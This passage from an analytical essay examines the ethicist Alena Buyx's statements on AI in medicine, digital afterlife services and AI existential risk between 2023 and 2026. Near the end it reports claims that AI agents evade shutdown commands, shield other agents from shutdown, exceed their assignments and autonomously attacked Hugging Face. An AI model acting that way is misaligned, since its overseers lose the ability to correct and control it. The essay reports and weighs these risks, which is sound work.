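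Psychotherapy is the hardest case for her, because talking is most of the treatment. In 2023 Buyx called it one of the few areas of medicine where AI systems at least suggest that they could largely or even completely replace the professionals. "Suggest" is the right word, because a program can offer conversation without being able to do everything a therapist does. If therapy works through the relationship with another person, the council's rule rules out complete replacement. But part of therapy is exercises that patients do on their own, and a program could help with those, especially while someone waits for a place.

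Psychotherapy is no longer such an exception. The University of Potsdam's *My Doctor, the Chatbot?* (2026), an interview with the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch, describes AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pushing into the healthcare market while more and more people put health questions to freely available chatbots. Often no doctor is involved, so a rule that AI should remain a tool in a doctor's hands does not cover these users. The chatbot's medical knowledge would be little reassurance. *Health advice from a chatbot?*, from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), reports on an Oxford study in which the errors arose in the interaction between patients and the AI.

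Buyx does not seem to have published a position on such chatbots in 2025 or 2026. The programme for Gesund mit KI's public discussion *Bestimmt KI über den Wert von Leben?* ("Does AI determine the value of life?"), in Munich on 7 October 2026, lists her as a speaker with a gynaecologist and a palliative care doctor on how much decision-making power AI may have in medicine. It does not include her answer.

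### Digital copies of the dead and AI partners

In the ARD documentary of January 2025, the journalist Frank Seibert looked into AI copies of dead relatives and relationships with AI partners. According to MCML, Buyx explored the moral questions both raise and how they challenge our understanding of intimacy, love and mortality. MCML's summary contains no verdict from her.

bidt's *Digital afterlife* describes a whole industry of such services, some of which help people actively remember friends and relatives, and AI simulations of the dead play a particularly important role in it. The council's test of who gains and who loses gives a mixed answer here. A widow who talks to a copy of her husband has an option that she did not have before. She may also find it harder to stop than to start, and a company can raise the price or close the service. Her husband can no longer act for reasons of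 his own or answer for what he says, yet the copy keeps producing new sentences in his name. His consent while he was alive would help, but he could not have foreseen everything the copy might tell her.

AI partners are harder to judge by what Buyx has said elsewhere. Her rule for nursing protects an existing human relationship, which a lonely person with an AI partner may not have. The AI could still narrow that person's life if it took away their wish to meet other people. And if the council is right that machines cannot have intentions in the full sense, only the person feels affection. That is a strong objection to a service that lets users believe the AI returns their affection, but a much weaker objection to an adult's choice to use it for company knowing that it doesn't.

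## How does Buyx answer hype and alarm about AI, and has the answer changed?

The warning that Buyx answered on n-tv and ZDF in 2023 was almost certainly the extinction statement, which Blätter's *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist, könnte sie katastrophale oder existenzielle Risiken* (2023) dates to 30 May. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reports that some 350 people signed it, including the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, who also signed it, had spoken about the dangers of AI before the US Senate two weeks earlier. But the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine describes a warning from various developers and scientists, which fits a joint statement better than one man's testimony.

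Buyx said the vehemence of the developers' warning could be seen as a wake-up call that there were already major challenges. She reminded viewers that laws already applied to AI and that new ones were being drafted. Above all, she said, everyone involved should agree on red lines, including that AI should not replace humans. Society also had to plan ahead for changes in the labour market and contain dangerous applications and increasingly powerful misinformation. She added that politicians and the public must demand this from the big companies.

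The signatories had warned of human extinction, and Buyx responded by talking mostly about problems people already had. To some extent this changed the subject, since viewers afraid of extinction heard about jobs and fake news. A more charitable reading is that larger dangers would require the same measures (laws, red lines, pressure on companies), and that "dangerous applications" is broad enough to cover them. She also said that the technology was developing rapidly and had to be controlled. But the institute's summary includes no estimate of how likely a disaster is, so it would be wrong to cite the two interviews as endorsing or rejecting the statement.

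That March, Buyx had treated the excitement about ChatGPT in much the same way. At the press conference, she pointed out that people had been living with machine-learning algorithms for much longer, for example in cancer diagnosis and vocabulary practice.

### The optimist in Heilbronn

Buyx addressed hype and alarm most directly in a public lecture in Heilbronn, part of the "Bürger-Uni" (citizens' university) series. It was not a media appearance, and what she said there is known from the host's press release on the portal PresseBox. The release is undated, but it was online by 22 July 2024 and describes her as a former member of the Ethics Council, so the lecture most likely took place in spring or early summer 2024.

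Buyx told the audience, "I'm an optimist," and called the debate very hysterical. She thought that people who expected AI to solve the shortage of skilled workers and climate change were wrong, and so were those who saw it as the biggest threat to humanity, "Schwarzenegger-style". She described AI as a dual-use technology, one that can serve good and harmful ends, and compared it to nuclear power.

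Her examples were better than the slogan. She said that calculating the molecules for a new drug used to take years and now took six hours, which still gave her goosebumps. She also described an algorithm that recognised tuberculosis in 70 per cent of cases, while humans managed 50. It had used only the edges of the images, which showed whether they came from a stationary or a mobile device. The type of device may indicate which patients are likely to be ill, but it is not a sign of disease, and the algorithm could fail as soon as a hospital bought new equipment. The tuberculosis example is a good answer to hype because it shows how an algorithm with an impressive score can be of very little use.

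Her example of the dangers was less careful. According to the press release, she said that the algorithm that can cure cancer also develops 40,000 toxic bioweapons in six hours. She was evidently referring to an experiment published in 2022, in which researchers at a small US drug company reversed the goal of their software to search for poisonous molecules. It produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. These were computer designs for chemicals, and the researchers made none of them. The wording may be the translator's error, since the English text also turns authorship into "authority".

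Her calm rested partly on the council's view that AI cannot surpass human intelligence, which she repeated in Heilbronn. Anyone sure of this has a good reason to dismiss stories about machines taking over, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since weakened that reason.

Buyx also called bans absolute nonsense, although earlier in the same lecture she had welcomed an EU ban on using facial recognition to monitor pupils. She presumably opposed banning the technology as a whole but accepted bans on particular uses, which would also fit the red lines she had demanded in 2023. She wanted transparency, mandatory labelling and common minimum standards worldwide. She said Europe could insist on such standards only if it kept up with others technologically.

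### September 2026

Two years later, the companies' warnings had become more specific. On 9 September 2026, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung ran a dpa report, *Drastische Mahnungen*, which said that an expert who considered the technology too dangerous had resigned from Anthropic and that OpenAI's head of research was concerned. Euronews' *KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst* (2026) linked the companies' calls for rules to this resignation and to reports that AI models had hacked into other people's systems.

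Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then argued in a blog post for slower development. One of his reasons was an attack that an AI system had carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside teams should get largely unrestricted access to the development, testing and monitoring of models at the leading US companies.
2. Democratic states should agree on common rules, voluntary at first and later binding. A model capable of breaking out of its test environment, for instance, would need a certificate that it was very unlikely to do so.
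3. States should coordinate the pace of development worldwide, with the option of stopping if risks appeared. This could include restraint in using AI to improve AI.

OpenAI and Google agreed with much of this. The Science Media Center Germany, which provides journalists with expert comment, asked nine researchers for their views. According to its summary in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), they consider the proposals sensible but unfinished, and think the risks are real but can hardly be quantified. One of the nine was Björn Ommer, Buyx's guest on "NANO Talk" a year earlier.

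Buyx's own remarks appeared during this debate. According to the agency item *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken*, she viewed the worldwide AI race with concern and said scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years. The headline presents the warning as hers, but in the text she refers to the warnings of others, which she presumably thought had some merit. The item paraphrases her, and news agencies tend to pick the most alarming part of what someone tells them.

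### What changed?

As in 2023, heads of AI companies had warned the public about their own products, so the occasion alone cannot explain why she sounded different.

Buyx's emphasis has shifted. In 2023 she was mainly concerned with how people use AI, including what it replaces, how it affects jobs and who spreads falsehoods with it. By September 2026 she was talking about the competition to build it. The shift seems recent. In March 2026, according to MCML's *Alena Buyx Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026), she discussed whether AI should make life-and-death decisions, which is still a question about what people should delegate and assumes they can choose.

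Her judgement of the risk probably changed too, though it is uncertain by how much. In Heilbronn she had treated the idea of AI as humanity's biggest threat as one half of a hysterical debate, whereas in 2026 she cited warnings of uncontrollable risks as grounds for concern. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because a risk can be uncontrollable without threatening all of humanity. She could also have held the same view in both years, but stressed the reassuring side to a lecture audience and the worrying side to a journalist. There is no sign that she gave up her optimism about medicine or her call for common standards.

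Buyx's October appearance on "Markus Lanz" does not settle the question, because the Express headline does not make clear whether she endorsed the scenarios of doom she talked about. *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen* (Ewald, 2026) concentrates on two of the other guests. Christoph Schell, head of the robot maker KUKA, complained that Germans talk much more about regulation than about progress. Sascha Lobo attacked Bill Gates, who had warned on American television that AI could trigger events that kill up to a billion people.

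Her concern about the race creates a problem for what she said in Heilbronn, because Europe has to join the race if it wants to keep up technologically. Fersen (2026), in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, criticises a stronger version of this idea, the belief that a country needs its own superintelligent AI to protect it from an opponent's. He argues that the plan works only if the country can control its own system, and that being ahead of an opponent is no evidence that it can. Buyx wanted parity for a milder purpose, as leverage in negotiations over standards. That could work if the negotiations succeed before everybody has caught up, but if they drag on, Europe will have added another competitor to the race.

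### Does the middle position understate the worst case?

A person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still give it priority. If AI had a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. "Neither one nor the other" does not answer this argument, which depends only on the worst case being bad enough to deserve a great deal of attention even at low odds.

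Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, rejects the numbers in such arguments. He called the estimate that AI has a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity false precision, because no method leads to that figure. The same objection applies to the one per cent above. It is a fair reply to anyone who calculates with these figures, but it gives no reason to think that the true risk is small.

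Buyx's own comparison of AI with nuclear power counts against her. Engineers put a containment building around a reactor in case of an accident they hope never happens. They do this without a reliable estimate of its probability, and it isn't considered hysterical. If AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, the middle position between hype and alarm should include expensive precautions against rare disasters, not just labelling and transparency.

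Hagendorff's account of how people might lose control is more helpful to her. He expects a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time, and considers a sudden takeover unlikely. People hand decisions to systems whose outputs nobody checks individually any more, and eventually they lack the time and the technical means to take those decisions back. In experiments, he says, AI agents already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from being shut down and pursue goals beyond their assignments. The damage stays small while such systems have little reach, and grows with their autonomy and access rights. He calls the Hugging Face attack an example of this, not an outlier.

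This is the welfare office's problem on a larger scale. An official who confirms every ranking without checking it has given up some control, even though no machine has rebelled. The council's demand for people who can check the results and must answer for them would help in both cases. On this account, Buyx's attention to everyday delegation did not distract from the larger danger. But it also means that her picture in Heilbronn left out a possibility between the miracle cure and the Terminator, a gradual loss of control that could end very badly. A listener who had learned to laugh at Schwarzenegger might not recognise it.

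How far along this path AI is remains disputed. Fersen cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which states that current systems do not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, although relevant abilities are advancing. The report came out in February, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its assessment is already somewhat old.

### Does talk of catastrophe serve the companies?

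Other critics think Buyx concedes too much to the alarm. In Übermedien's *„Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten“* (2026), a podcast episode from a German site for media criticism, the journalist Eva Wolfangel says that reporters covering the supposed AI apocalypse keep spreading the AI companies' narratives. Such coverage can serve as publicity, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Hagendorff and colleagues were answering a briefing that named this interest in publicity and also an interest in protection, since a company that has warned in advance is better protected when something goes wrong. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, an interview with the market researcher Sebastian Koth, starts with the question of why companies would ask for rules that could restrict them.

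Another worry is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present dangers. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI warned of the end of humanity, three researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences responded in ÖAW's *KI* by turning to what is already at stake. Buyx's 2023 answer had the same strength, because she moved from extinction to misinformation and jobs and so kept the companies from choosing the topic. She was less wary of their motives, at least in the institute's summary, which presents the developers' vehemence as a sign of real challenges without mentioning what they might gain from it.

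A self-interested warning can still be true. A drug company may report a side effect to avoid lawsuits, but patients still have reason to read the leaflet. Hagendorff, who has no AI products to sell, said that the direction of Amodei's demands was right. He also found self-interest in the plan itself, because Amodei makes the slowdown conditional on the United States extending its lead over China. Hagendorff considers a national arms race incompatible with a coordinated slowdown. His response is better than dismissing the whole warning, because it separates the parts of the proposal that would restrict Anthropic from the part that would suit it.

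Buyx's reference to many years of scientific warnings is also a partial answer. If researchers raised the problem before these companies had anything to sell, it can't be merely a marketing idea. The companies could still be exploiting it now, and some of the scientists who warn today work for them.

Buyx demands that politicians and the public hold the companies to account, but this also requires people who can inspect the models, and Germany has few. Hagendorff says the country has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and trains almost nobody to test models independently. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the head of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, proposed an inspection body for the US technology companies, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Warnungen vor KI-Gefahren* (2026). Such a body would partly address Buyx's remark in Heilbronn that AI can't be a complete black box,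 but it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

### The rules that were on their way

Buyx correctly told viewers in 2023 that new rules were coming. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It came into force that August, with its obligations starting in stages. The first bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. If Buyx did speak in Heilbronn in the first half of 2024, the classroom ban she welcomed was still months from taking effect.

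The Act also deals with some of the dangers that later worried her. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the models' serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them from August 2026.

Progress has been slower on the systems the council examined most closely. The Act requires human oversight of software that helps decide on welfare benefits, originally from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these obligations to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to as late as August 2028. Patients and benefit claimants who were reassured by Buyx in 2023 could therefore wait more than four years for these protections.

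Other items on her list lie largely outside the Act. It does not forbid employers to replace workers with AI, and it does not limit how fast companies may develop more capable models. The EU alone could not set that pace for laboratories in California or China. Addressing the race that worried Buyx in September 2026 would take the kind of international agreement that Amodei described in his third step, and he doubted that autocratic states would join one.
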